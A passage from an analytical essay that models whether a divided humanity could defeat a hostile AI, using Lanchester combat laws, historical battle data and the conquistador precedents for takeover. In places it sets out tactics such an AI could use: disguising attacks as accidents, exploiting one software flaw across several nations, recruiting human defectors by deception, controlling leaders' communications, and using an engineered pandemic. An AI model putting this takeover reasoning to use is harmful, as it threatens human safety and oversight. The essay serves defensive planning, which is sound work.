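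Dinges found that the linear law fit Kursk best, explaining 62% of the variation in daily losses when the data covered only fighting units. A *logarithmic law*, in which losses depend only on a side's own size, explained 54%, and the square law 29%. Bracken also favoured the linear law for the Ardennes. But Ronald Fricker, who used data from the whole campaign and added air sorties, concluded in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) that neither the linear nor the square law fits. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Lucas and Turkes found that many versions of Lanchester's equations fit about equally well, but none with constant coefficients fits very well.

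One likely reason is that a campaign is a series of battles rather than a single one. MacKay suggests that good records probably describe a series of small engagements, since careful record-keeping is unlikely during the constant slaughter that the equations describe. The equations fitted the Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea better when it was analysed as three separate battles than as one. Chung and Jeong (2024) split the armoured losses in the war between Russia and Ukraine into subsets and fitted separate equations to each. The Kursk fits were best when Dinges left out units that weren't fighting.

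If only engaged forces affect losses, as that last result suggests, R should be the ratio of forces that can reach the fight, which may be far below the ratio of total resources. MacKay also cites an analysis of many battles whose exponents imply a = 0.7, so it seems unlikely that data at this scale generally tend towards the square law. The law may still describe single engagements in which everyone can see and shoot at everyone else.

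A planner worried about division should assume an exponent a of 2 or more, while one worried about a technologically superior AI should assume 1. Either assumption could be far off. The exponent a is different from the decisiveness d, which researchers estimate separately, using the outcomes of past battles.

### Recovery, retreat and learning

At R = 10, humans split into twenty parts have only an even chance of winning in Park and Tegmark's model with d = 1, but they are sure to win under the square law with equal quality. Each part is half the AI's size, so under the square law it removes a quarter of the AI's original fighting strength. The fourth part therefore destroys the AI, and humans lose a fifth of their forces.

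Luck explains some of the difference, but the AI's recovery between battles explains more. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes the basic Lanchester model as having two isolated sides without reinforcements. If the AI instead rebuilds itself completely after each victory, it wins every battle against a weaker human part, and the limit falls from R²/e to R/√e, or from a hundred parts to ten. This is also the limit in Park and Tegmark's model when d is very high. If the AI can replace half its losses before the next battle, the limit is about fifty.

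An AI could probably replace lost copies of its software very quickly, but replacing the chips they run on would be much harder. The faster it recovers, the less the parts of humanity that fight first achieve. Destroying data centres and chip factories might therefore help a divided humanity more than destroying the AI's drones, even if the drones do the immediate damage. The problem is worse if the AI takes over the resources of the countries it defeats, or if some of them join it.

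In both models, each part also fights to the finish, but real armies usually stop long before that. If every human part surrenders after losing 30% of its units, then under the square law it will have done 51% of the damage it could have done, since a force does the most harm while it is still large. The limit therefore falls from a hundred parts to 51. If the parts retreat instead, they keep 70% of their units and can fight again, perhaps together. If they surrender without a fight, as many Italians in North Africa more or less did, the AI stays at full strength.

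The assumption that nobody learns is the least realistic, and it probably makes the models too pessimistic about humans. Take 200 parts at R = 10, which is twice the limit under the square law with equal quality. If the parts keep fighting separately, the AI beats them all and keeps 71% of its units. But they could wait until as late as the 185th defeat to unite and still win, because the fifteen remaining parts together would be slightly stronger than the weakened AI. Even if the AI recovered completely after every battle, it would have to destroy nine tenths of the human side before it could match the rest united.

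It is hard to imagine 180 countries falling one by one while the others carry on as before. An AI would do better to make its early attacks look like accidents or ordinary crime, or to win so fast that the remaining countries had no time to agree on a response. In Park and Tegmark's condition, each loss makes complacent members more willing to make sacrifices for unity, but after enough losses the survivors may give up on uniting because they think it can no longer save them.

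The AI can also learn how humans fight from each victory. If each one makes its units 5% more effective, the limit under the square law falls from a hundred parts to about 43. This advantage would grow if all its copies could share what one learned, while human armies kept their own lessons secret or took months to pass them on. Humans could reduce this advantage by sharing reports from each attack immediately, even if they couldn't agree on a common command.

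Finally, an AI may not have to choose between concentrating its forces and attacking everywhere. An army in Prussia can't also be in Austria, so dividing it weakens it in each place. But an AI can use the same software flaw against several countries' networks at once. In such an attack, it doesn't need to defeat its opponents one at a time, and neither model puts a useful limit on the number of parts. Humans' defense would depend instead on whether their networks share the same flaws and how quickly the first victim warns the others.

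## Battle records: how decisive an advantage in force has been

To estimate decisiveness, d, researchers need a list of battles that gives each side's strength and the winner. Safety margins depend heavily on the estimate. If humans have ten times the AI's resources (a resource ratio R of 10), one estimate, from the Second World War, implies that they could lose about 80% of their strength and still have a 90% chance of winning. Another, from older European battles, implies that their chance would be below 90% even if they were perfectly united.

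### Hwang's two sets of battles

Both estimates are Hwang's. The older data set contains 315 battles from Bodart's 1908 catalogue. Hwang calls them seventeenth-century battles, although more than 40% come from the War of the Spanish Succession and the Great Northern War, which mostly took place after 1700. The armies ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 soldiers, with a median of 15,000. The newer data set contains 188 observations of fighting between Allied and German forces, from a 1987 book by military historian Trevor Dupuy.

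Hwang used a general formula, with the ratio and difference forms as limiting cases, to test which of them predicts the winner better. If p is the chance that a side with force H beats a side with force A, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = κ × (H^(1 − ρ) − A^(1 − ρ)) / (1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0, this is the difference form with steepness κ. As ρ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches κ × ln(H / A), which is the ratio form with d = κ. For values of ρ in between, a two-to-one advantage helps more in a large battle than in a small one, but size matters less than under the difference form.

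For each of the older battles, Hwang picked one side at random and noted whether it won. He then found the values of κ and ρ that made these results most probable, allowing for some armies fighting better than others. The best estimate of ρ was 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 1.55, which includes the ratio form and excludes the difference form. Four further versions, which left out different battles or used different controls, gave estimates of ρ between 1.00 and 1.28.

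When 20,000 soldiers fight 10,000 equally good ones, Hwang's fitted ratio form gives the larger army a 62% chance of winning, and the fitted difference form gives it 55%. For 200,000 against 100,000, the ratio form still gives 62%, but the difference form gives 88%.

The results of the 315 battles were about 300,000 times as likely under the ratio form as under the difference form. The two forms predicted the winner about equally often, in 213 and 206 battles respectively, but that count treats a correct 51% forecast the same as a correct 90% one. Hwang still calls the preference for the ratio form tentative, because these wars may have been unusual.

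Dupuy's data give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so Hwang could not test the difference form on the Second World War battles. The abstract of Hwang's later article, *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (2012), reports an estimate of ρ from both sets of battles.

### What the estimates imply at ten to one

Using the ratio form, Hwang estimated a decisiveness of 0.70 for the older battles (standard error 0.12) and 3.42 for the Second World War battles (standard error 0.68). An army twice as strong as its opponent would win 62% of the time at the lower value and 91% at the higher. Hirshleifer had described the huge advantage of being slightly stronger as typical of war, but Hwang found it only in the Second World War battles.

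The table puts both estimates, and the ends of their 95% confidence intervals, into the break-even formula with R = 10:

| Battles | d | Cohesion for 50% | Cohesion for 90% | Cohesion for 99% | Chance if fully united |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, low end | 0.47 | 0.10 | out of reach | out of reach | 74.6% |
| Older, estimate | 0.70 | 0.10 | out of reach | out of reach | 83.5% |
| Older, high end | 0.94 | 0.10 | out of reach | out of reach | 89.7% |
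| Second World War, low end | 2.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 99.2% |
| Second World War, estimate | 3.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 99.96% |
| Second World War, high end | 4.75 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | over 99.99% |

The Second World War figures suggest that humans could lose between 71% and 84% of their strength to poor coordination and still have a 90% chance of winning. For a 99% chance, the range widens to between 10% and 74%, so even taken at face value, the data don't show whether humans could lose only a tenth of their strength or most of it.

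At the older estimate, humans would need 23 times the AI's resources for a 90% chance of winning and 685 times for a 99% chance, even with no coordination loss. Few real armies have had so large an advantage, so these figures require extrapolating the formula well beyond the evidence. The Second World War thresholds are safer in this respect because they correspond to delivering 1.9 and 3.8 times the AI's force, and Dupuy's data include ratios up to 7.5.

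The Second World War interval may still be too narrow. The lowest ratio in the data, 0.1326, is the inverse of the highest, 7.54, and the median is exactly 1, as would be expected if 94 engagements appeared twice, once from each side. Counting a battle twice adds no information, so if this happened, the interval should run from about 1.5 to 5.3. At the low end, a 90% chance would require a cohesion of 0.42, and even full cohesion would not give a 99% chance.

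### Headcounts and combat power

In Hwang's estimates, numbers were about five times as decisive in Hitler's time as in Louis XIV's. Hwang measured force in different ways for the two periods, which might account for much of the gap.

For the older battles, force means the number of soldiers. This is a noisy measure of strength because it leaves out cannon, training, supplies and morale. Such noise usually makes the estimated exponent too low. If half the variation in the recorded ratios were noise, the true exponent would be roughly 1.4. Humans would then need a cohesion of about 0.48 for a 90% chance of winning, which is unattainable under the lower estimate.

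Combat power, a composite score, may have the opposite problem. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) point out in *Technologies of Conflict* that historians who assess an army after the fact know whether it won and may rate the winners too highly, which would make strength look more decisive than it was. They also cite evidence that the bias isn't severe. If it were, historians' ratings of morale, initiative and so on should all correlate very strongly with victory, and only a few do.

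*On the Production of Victory* (2002), by Rotte and Schmidt, gives some reason to doubt the high figure. It covers battles from 1600 to 1973 and estimates the attacker's chance of winning from the force ratio, leadership, morale, surprise and other factors. According to Jia and Skaperdas's table of the results, attackers had an average advantage of 2.2 to one. Near that average, raising the ratio by one added only about five percentage points to their chance of winning, which corresponds to a d of about 0.5 if that chance was between 30% and 70%. Better leadership added 45 percentage points and better morale added 27.

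Rotte and Schmidt nevertheless conclude that superior numbers have remained crucial throughout modern history. Their model may also understate how much numbers matter, because historians might credit good leadership for a victory that was really due to a larger army. But if d were generally above 3 in modern battles, such a small effect would be surprising in data that run to 1973.

### Why battles are poor experiments

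Battle records make numbers look less decisive than they would be in a fight that neither side could avoid, because commanders choose when to fight. A general with 10,000 soldiers who sees 20,000 approaching will usually retreat, unless the smaller army has a strong position or much better troops. The outnumbered armies in these records are therefore stronger than their numbers suggest. Jia and Skaperdas compare this to an old problem in the economics of production, where researchers can't treat a firm's inputs as independent causes of its output because the firm chooses them.

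The course of a battle also changes the forces in it. A side that is clearly winning may send its reserves elsewhere, and a side that expects to lose may stop committing troops. The first effect makes the winner look smaller and the second makes the loser look smaller, so they bias d in opposite directions. In a study of professional basketball, Jia dealt with a similar problem by dropping games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, and games near the end of the season, when some teams had little left to play for. Jia and Skaperdas expect less of this feedback in large battles than in small ones.

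They recommend removing suspect battles and using instrumental variables, which are outside events that affect the result only by changing the forces. One example would be a storm that delayed one army's reinforcements without reaching the battlefield, but estimating an exponent would require many such events.

Jia and colleagues prefer data on individual contestants to data on teams, because a team's results also depend on how well its members coordinate and how much they free-ride. This problem is particularly relevant to battle data, because armies are teams and some of the sides in Hwang's older battles were alliances. If allied armies were less effective than expected for their size, the estimate of d already includes some coordination loss, and subtracting it again through cohesion would count it twice.

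Coordination loss may be modest once allies are on the battlefield together. Researchers writing in Military Strategy Magazine examined 492 major battles between 1900 and 2003 and found that sides combining forces from several countries won almost 54% of their engagements. These coalitions may have won because they brought more troops, so the figure doesn't show that they coordinated well.

Technology changes too. Rotte and Schmidt divide warfare since 1600 into seven technological periods, and Hwang's older battles span the first two. Jia and Skaperdas note that the standard tests for such breaks in data are weak and generally suit only linear models. Nobody can extrapolate a trend to the 2020s from two estimates, one from around 1700 and one from the 1940s, that use different measures of force.

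The difficulty of telling the leading formulas apart may matter less than Jia and Skaperdas suggest. They cite comparisons of the logit and the probit, which differ only in the assumed distribution of luck. Hwang's battle data distinguish the ratio form from the difference form much more clearly. On the Second World War estimate, replacing the logit with a probit that has the same slope at even odds lowers the cohesion needed for a 99% chance of winning from 0.38 to about 0.30. That is a smaller change than moving from one end of the confidence interval to the other.

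Computer games avoid several of these problems because the software records exactly what each side brought. Mildenberger and Pietri (2018), in *How does size matter for military success?*, used 19,229 battles that players of a virtual world fought in January 2011. They compared four formulas, and the best one depended on the difference between the two sides' forces divided by their total. Doubling both sides leaves this quantity unchanged, so the result agrees with Hwang's finding that proportions matter more than absolute gaps. However, players risk game assets rather than their lives, and they can choose their fights, as generals do.

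### From battles to wars

A war usually consists of many battles, so the stronger side should be more likely to win the war than a single battle. Suppose a side loses the war when it falls three battles behind, and each battle is independent with the same ratio of forces. The odds of winning the war are the battle odds cubed, so decisiveness triples. The older estimate of decisiveness rises from 0.70 to 2.1, and the cohesion that humans need for a 90% chance at R = 10 falls from an impossible 2.3 to 0.28.

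Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, models war as a similar tug-of-war. Each battle is an auction in which both combatants pay their bids and the higher bidder wins. The bids alone decide each battle, but the war as a whole still gives some support to the ratio form, because neither side knows how much the other's combatants value victory.

Actual wars have been much less kind to the stronger side. Arreguin-Toft (2001) studied wars in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power, a measure based on population and armed forces. A summary of his later book, the French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), reproduces the results:

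| Period | Wars | Stronger side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

Over the two centuries, the stronger side won 71% of these wars. If it had ten times the enemy's power (R = 10) and used all of it, that win rate would imply a d of only about 0.4. Under the same assumption, d would be about zero for the wars after 1950, meaning that the tenfold advantage made no difference.

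A more plausible explanation is that the stronger side used only part of its power. A 71% success rate means that it delivered about 13% of its potential if d is 3.42, as in the Second World War, or about 25% if d is 1. Win rates alone can't separate these explanations, because a low d and a low delivered share both make the stronger side lose more often. Great powers fighting far from home often had less at stake than their opponents and other uses for their armies. Humans fighting for survival should be willing to commit much more, at least if they agree that their survival is at stake.

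National power may also be a bad measure of fighting strength. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) found that the standard ratio of military capabilities is barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of military disputes between states. A score built from the same data with machine learning predicted outcomes about ten times better. So material strength seems to matter, but dividing one country's total by another's loses most of the information.

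*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) uses the escalation and outcomes of international disputes to estimate how much countries' effort and effectiveness contribute to a coalition's strength. Its model allows for free-riding and competition between partners. In its estimates, demographic and economic characteristics matter most for military effectiveness, and the type of government matters less. This approach is probably more useful than a single exponent for questions about human cohesion, because it is meant to separate the resources countries have from those they choose to use.

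Decisiveness can therefore be higher or lower in wars than in battles, depending on the weaker side's options. If the weaker side must keep fighting, repeated battles favour the stronger side. If it can hide, wait and inflict more losses than the stronger side will accept, a large advantage in resources may matter little. An AI with many hidden copies might be able to use this strategy.

### Does any of this apply to an AI?

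The best argument for a rough transfer comes from a simple model of search. Suppose humans and an AI are both searching for a decisive software flaw or weapon, each unit of resources allows one attempt, and whoever makes the best attempt wins. If all attempts are equally promising, each is equally likely to be the best, so a side that makes ten of the eleven attempts wins with probability 10/11. This is the ratio form with d = 1. Jia and Skaperdas credit Fu and Lu with this interpretation of the formula. It doesn't rely on data from old battles or assumptions about soldiers or tanks, and d = 1 lies between Hwang's two estimates.

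Decisiveness (d) should be higher when a conflict has thousands of small encounters, because luck averages out. A long war of drones and factories might resemble the Second World War in this way. A conflict that depends on one or two surprises should have a lower d. A range of about 0.5 to 4 therefore seems plausible.

However, all of Hwang's evidence comes from human armies that fought in the same places with broadly similar weapons. Hwang cites Stephen Biddle's argument that, even among human armies, the way modern forces are used can make numerical superiority almost irrelevant. An AI might find tactics that no human army has faced, which a single exponent fitted to past battles would not capture. One could treat better tactics as a lower R, but nobody knows how much lower.

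Another problem is that commanders can choose their battles, which affects the forecast as well as the estimate. At d = 0.70, a united humanity with R = 10 would win about 83% of conflicts if they started at random moments. But a patient AI would wait until its chances were unusually good, perhaps after finding a flaw in human defences, so humans would win fewer of the conflicts that actually happened. Humans would do better if they found the AI early and forced it to fight before it was ready.

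Planners should probably use a d of about 1 and treat the Second World War estimate as the optimistic case, because guessing too high is more dangerous than guessing too low. If they assume a d of 3.42 and let cohesion fall to 0.19, they will expect a 90% chance of winning at R = 10, but if d is really 1, the chance is only 66%.

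## Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso: when part of the larger side changes sides

A weak AI could also win by bringing part of the human side over to its own. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that an AI with few resources might take over the world because small forces have done similar things before. Kokotajlo describes three European expeditions of the early sixteenth century that each beat a much larger opponent, with technology and strategy that he considers better but not vastly better. In Mexico, where the records are fullest, local allies made up at least about 98% of the winning army.

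Allies like these hurt the larger side more than bystanders do. If 99 equal human blocs face an AI the size of one bloc, the sides become even when 98 of the blocs stay out, or when just 49 join the AI.

### Three small expeditions

Hernán Cortés reached the central Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519. The Aztec Empire had several million people. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's force at about 500 men. Hassig (2016), in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, counts about 450, of whom some 300 marched inland towards the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way, they fought Tlaxcala, an independent state that was losing a long war against the Aztecs. The Spaniards had lost more than 45 men and were almost out of food when Tlaxcala proposed an alliance. According to Hassig, the Tlaxcalans had noticed that Spanish weapons could break open enemy formations. The Spaniards had too few men to exploit the gaps,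 but Tlaxcala had plenty of soldiers who could.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November, seized its ruler, Moctezuma, and governed through him for about eight months, until the city rose against the Spaniards. In June 1520 Cortés had about 1,300 Spaniards and had brought another 2,000 Tlaxcalan warriors, but he had to flee by night and lost more than 860 of the Spaniards. Less than a year later, he attacked again with about 600 Spaniards and 60,000 to 75,000 allies, and the city surrendered in August 1521. Smallpox had struck in the meantime, and Cortés had built 13 ships to control the lake around the city, so the allies weren't the only difference. But he won with about half as many Spaniards as before and about thirty times as many allies.

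Other counts of the allies vary widely. Kokotajlo gives 80,000 to 200,000. In *Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk, 2007), Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall count about 500 Spaniards and at least 24,000 allies in the besieging army. They explain that Spanish accounts often left the allies out, or listed only their captains, each of whom might lead 200 or 400 men.

Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* rounds this up to 200 and puts the Inca population at about 10 million. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro promised to come in peace, ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, took him hostage and gave orders through him for months. After killing him, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. A later puppet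 ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the city. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, wanted ports from which Portugal could control trade in the Indian Ocean. His best-known success was the capture of Malacca, in present-day Malaysia, in 1511. In his letters he mentioned 700 Portuguese and 300 Indian auxiliaries, while Giovanni da Empoli, a Florentine merchant, counted 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian allies. The sultan had about 20,000 men, but Albuquerque reported that only 4,000 were ready for battle. The defenders outnumbered the attackers by anywhere from less than two to one to 20 to one, depending on which figures are right.

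| Campaign | Europeans | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 500 to 1,000 | 24,000 to 200,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 warriors |
| Inca Empire, from 1532 | 168 at first | thousands, later on | about 10 million people |
| Malacca, 1511 | 700 to 1,500 | 300 to 800 | 4,000 to 20,000 soldiers |

By Kokotajlo's figures, Aztec warriors would have outnumbered the 600 Spaniards by at least 133 to one if the Spaniards had fought alone. Adding Hassig's count of the Spaniards' allies lowers the ratio to between about even and five to one.

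### Staying out and changing sides

Malacca had both bystanders and defectors. The sultan's admiral apparently sailed to Singapore with his forces and took no part in the defence, which weakened the sultan but added nothing to the Portuguese force. Kampar, one of the sultan's territories, gave the Portuguese a base, which strengthened them as well as weakening the sultan.

Let the AI's force be 1 and the human force R. If a share f of the human side stays out, the ratio of forces falls to R(1 − f). If the same share joins the AI and fights equally well for it, the ratio falls to

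R(1 − f) / (1 + Rf)

The sides are even when each expression equals 1. This happens when (R − 1)/R of the larger side stays out, or when half that share, (R − 1)/(2R), defects. At R = 10, that means 90% staying out or 45% defecting.

Defection is much worse than this factor of two suggests if humans want better than even odds. Suppose they need a ratio of forces r for the chance of winning they want. They can then afford to lose a share 1 − r/R to passivity, or (R − r) / (R(1 + r)) to defection:

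| Resource ratio and goal | Largest passive share | Largest defecting share |
|---|---|---|
| R = 10, 50% chance | 90% | 45% |
| R = 10, 90% chance, d = 1 | 10% | 1% |
| R = 10, 90% chance, d = 3 | 79% | 26% |
| R = 99, 50% chance | 99% | 49% |
| R = 99, 90% chance, d = 1 | 91% | 9% |
| R = 99, 90% chance, d = 3 | 98% | 32% |

The first defectors matter most because the AI starts out small. If one of the 99 blocs changes sides, the ratio falls from 99 to 1 to 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. Fifty blocs would have to stay out to lower the ratio as much. Under the difference form of the contest function, where only the gap between the forces matters, one defection always has the same effect as two blocs staying out.

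Extra resources are also a poor defence against defection. If R is large enough, humans can keep their advantage even when nearly everyone stays out. But however large R is, they lose it once half their resources change sides, and at d = 1 they can't keep a 90% chance of winning if more than a tenth do. A formula that contains only R and human cohesion misses this, because defection also adds to the AI's resources.

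Defectors may be less useful to their new side than to their old one. If they deliver only half their strength to the AI, the share of humanity that must defect to make the sides even at R = 10 rises from 45% to 60%. But an engineer who gives an AI the passwords to a data centre contributes far more than one engineer's work.

This arithmetic suggests that keeping a wavering government neutral brings most of the benefit of persuading it to fight on the human side. Suppose ten equal blocs face an AI the size of one bloc, d is 1, and one of them is wavering. Humans have an 82% chance of winning if it joins the AI, 90% if it stays neutral and 91% if it fights on their side.

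### How someone could end up on an AI's side

People could help an AI without wanting it to rule the world. An AI with money could hire people who don't know who is paying them. It could also lie about its aims or who backs it. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés and Pizarro may have gained their first audiences because they claimed to represent a powerful state, even though Cortés was disobeying the governor of Cuba.

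Some people might side with an AI for good reasons of their own. Tlaxcala joined Cortés because it wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and a government that is losing to a rival might accept an AI's help for a similar reason. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. The group with advisers wins, but by the end the AIs are in charge and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't.

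Moctezuma's and Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying their captive rulers' orders after the Spaniards had begun to dictate them. A great many people thus helped the Spaniards without being persuaded to change sides. An AI that controlled a president's communications, or the software through which an army receives its orders, might gain the help of thousands of loyal people in the same way.

AI systems working for humans could also defect to the hostile AI, a risk with no sixteenth-century counterpart. Suppose R is 10 and AI systems provide half of the human force. If they all joined the hostile AI, humans would have 5 units against 6 and a 45% chance of winning at d = 1. If humans managed to switch them all off first, they would have 5 units against 1 and an 83% chance. A reliable off switch would therefore be valuable even if using it removed half of humans' strength. Experiments on teams of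 AI agents provide some evidence about how likely AI systems are to side with each other.

### Smallpox

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that disease explains the conquest of the Americas. Matthew Barnett, one of his critics, pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and attributed the difference to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases. *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, a medical review, calls smallpox the pivotal factor in Cortés's victory. Hassig estimates that it killed about 40% of the people of central Mexico within a year.

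Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success. In Mexico, smallpox arrived only in 1520, after Cortés had captured Moctezuma and allied with Tlaxcala. Kokotajlo adds that it struck Cortés's allies too. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* reports that Spaniards were immune, but nearly all the soldiers on both sides were indigenous. Kokotajlo also argues that an epidemic that cut an empire's strength by 90% would still leave it hundreds or thousands of times stronger than the invaders. He briefly added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long history books.

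One of those books was a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of both conquests. Kokotajlo published forecasts in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* before reading it. He was 80% confident that he would give Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. After reading the book he did, and he thought the chance might even be above 50%. Publishing the forecasts first was a good idea, but he also judged the results himself. The book also seems to be William Prescott's. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) describes how historians have since rejected Prescott's picture of brave and resourceful Europeans as the main actors. A reader of Prescott is likely to come away thinking that the Spaniards would have managed without smallpox.

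Kokotajlo is right that deaths alone don't explain the result. If smallpox kills 40% of each indigenous army, the ratio between them stays the same. Barnett's stronger point is that an epidemic also destroys a state's ability to act as one, because it kills leaders and breaks chains of command. Hassig's account supports this. Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahua, died of smallpox within months, and the next ruler couldn't regain control of the cities that paid tribute to the Aztecs. In Peru, smallpox had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war. Disease mattered at least partly because it reduced cohesion and made defection easier. An AI might get the same effect from an engineered pandemic, or from any other disaster that left people unsure whose orders to follow.

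### Allies with their own aims

Dyck, who reviews eight recent histories of the conquests, considers it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. In one of the books, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of Mesoamerica. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans probably prompted Cortés's massacre of nobles in Cholula to test his loyalty and bring Cholula back into alliance with them. On this view, the Tlaxcalans exploited their alliance with the Spaniards at least as much as the Spaniards did.

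Kokotajlo would probably accept much of this, since he attributes the conquests largely to diplomacy. But it makes the Mexican case a precedent for one large coalition beating another, rather than for a small force beating a large one. The smallest member of the winning coalition later took control.

Tlaxcala had never been on the Aztec side, so it wasn't really a defector either. Bueno Bravo (2015) distinguishes between groups that supported Cortés from the beginning and groups that deserted the Aztecs to join him. Ixtlilxochitl is closer to the second group. He had a claim to the throne of Tetzcoco, the empire's second city, and his presence in Cortés's army helped the Spaniards gain a base there. Adding up all human resources to get R assumes that humans start on the same side in a conflict with an AI, but some governments may see each other as a greater threat than the AI.

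An AI that wins with human allies still has to deal with them afterwards. In the example with 99 blocs, an AI that reaches parity through defections has 50 units, of which 49 belong to humans who could change their minds. The Kaqchikels of Guatemala allied with the Spaniards in the 1520s and later rose against them twice. But the Spaniards eventually broke their treaties with their Mexican allies and ruled over them. Kokotajlo suggests that disease may have helped, although he isn't sure. An AI could also face revolt unless it quickly built up its own forces or kept its allies from realising that they had a common enemy.

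### A divided attacker

The invaders themselves were divided. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés and bring him back, with a force about twice the size of Cortés's own. Cortés met it with 266 men and won, mainly through bribes and treachery, according to Hassig. He then returned to Tenochtitlan with about 1,300 Spaniards, most of whom had come with Narváez. Pizarro's men later fought a civil war against other conquistadors, and Afonso's rivals eventually had him demoted.

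This could mean that division isn't very harmful, which would be good news for humans. Kokotajlo instead thinks the conquistadors were presumably united in the ways that mattered, and he expects AI systems to be good at coordinating even while they compete. His explanation risks being circular unless someone can say in advance which ways matter. But the cases show that an attacker can win without the perfect cohesion that the break-even formula assumes for the AI, so occasional conflict among AI systems wouldn't by itself make humans safe.

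### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked the cases for their outcome. He argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that three such conquests by people from one small region in less than thirty years seem unlikely to be luck. He hadn't heard of Afonso when he started writing, but guessed from the first two cases that there would be others and went looking. This method is better than choosing three famous conquerors from all of history, but he was still looking for another successful conquest.

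Failures are easy to find. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado tried to take the northern part of the Inca Empire in 1534–35. His expedition suffered terrible losses in the snow of the Andes, then learned that another Spaniard had already founded Quito. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but lost it by 1556. Afonso failed to hold Goa on his first attempt in 1510, though he captured it later that year, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed. A commenter on Kokotajlo's follow-up added that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and even less in China.

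Not all of these failures show that large numbers protect people. Mountains and a Spanish rival stopped Alvarado, and Venezuela remained under European rule after the Welsers left. The Maya may be the most interesting comparison. According to the same commenter, they were more resilient because they were already fragmented, with no single emperor whose capture would deliver the whole country. If so, division can protect states from losing everything at once, even though it also lets an enemy defeat them one at a time.

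Nobody seems to have counted all the comparable expeditions, so their success rate is unknown. Three successes would be 30% of ten attempts but only 5% of sixty. Even a 5% rate would not be reassuring if attempts were frequent, because the chance of at least one success passes 50% after fourteen independent attempts.

### A bound without a probability

A more modest conclusion depends much less on the missing failures. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth of Tenochtitlan's troops. If starting numbers decided everything, under the ratio form with d = 1, such a force would win about once in a thousand attempts. Even if a hundred expeditions had faced those odds, the chance of two or more successes would be only about one in 200, yet both Mexico and Peru fell. Either d was far below 1, or the two sides' real strengths were very different from their starting numbers.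 Either way, a thousand-to-one advantage in numbers protected people much less than the ratio suggested. The conquests therefore limit how much safety humans can expect from a large R alone.

The conquests also show that a large technical advantage isn't always necessary, though the strength of this evidence depends on how large one thinks the technical gap was. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. Some military historians think the gap was enormous, because armies in the Americas had no horses, steel or pikes. After his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most important technology, followed by steel armour. If the gap was enormous, Mexico and Peru are precedents for an AI with much better weapons, and only Afonso's campaign is evidence that a modest advantage can be enough. But the defenders at Malacca may have outnumbered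 Afonso's force by less than two to one.

We can't estimate the probability of AI takeover from these cases. They leave out failed attempts, and the successes weren't independent, since Pizarro interviewed Cortés before leaving for Peru. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico eleven years earlier, and Atahualpa might not have let armed strangers so close if he had heard about Moctezuma. Humans today would probably hear within hours if an AI seized control of a government, unless it hid what it had done. They might still disagree about whether to believe the news, and some might see an opportunity in it, as Tlaxcala did.

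## How united AI agents have been: the July 2026 break-in and experiments on AI teams

Most of the break-even figures so far assume that the AI's copies never quarrel, though the Spaniards under Cortés and Pizarro quarrelled and still won. The ratio formula depends only on relative cohesion, so if the AI delivered only half its strength, humans would need only half as much cohesion. Evidence from 2026 on AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) suggests a cohesion of about 0.4 to over 0.9 when they can talk to each other. The figure seems to depend mostly on whether the agents share a goal and whether one of them takes charge.

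### Why copies of one model might act as one

Copies of a model have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so each copy can predict fairly well what the others will do. They may also have the same goals. Because copies are easy to make, a copy whose goal is the result rather than its own survival can sacrifice itself and let another take its place.

The argument about goals is weaker than it looks, because copies with identical instructions can have different goals. If a hundred copies each want to pass their own exam, they have a hundred different goals. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, the copies assumed that the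 others were obstructing them on purpose and escalated, for example by disabling each other's accounts.

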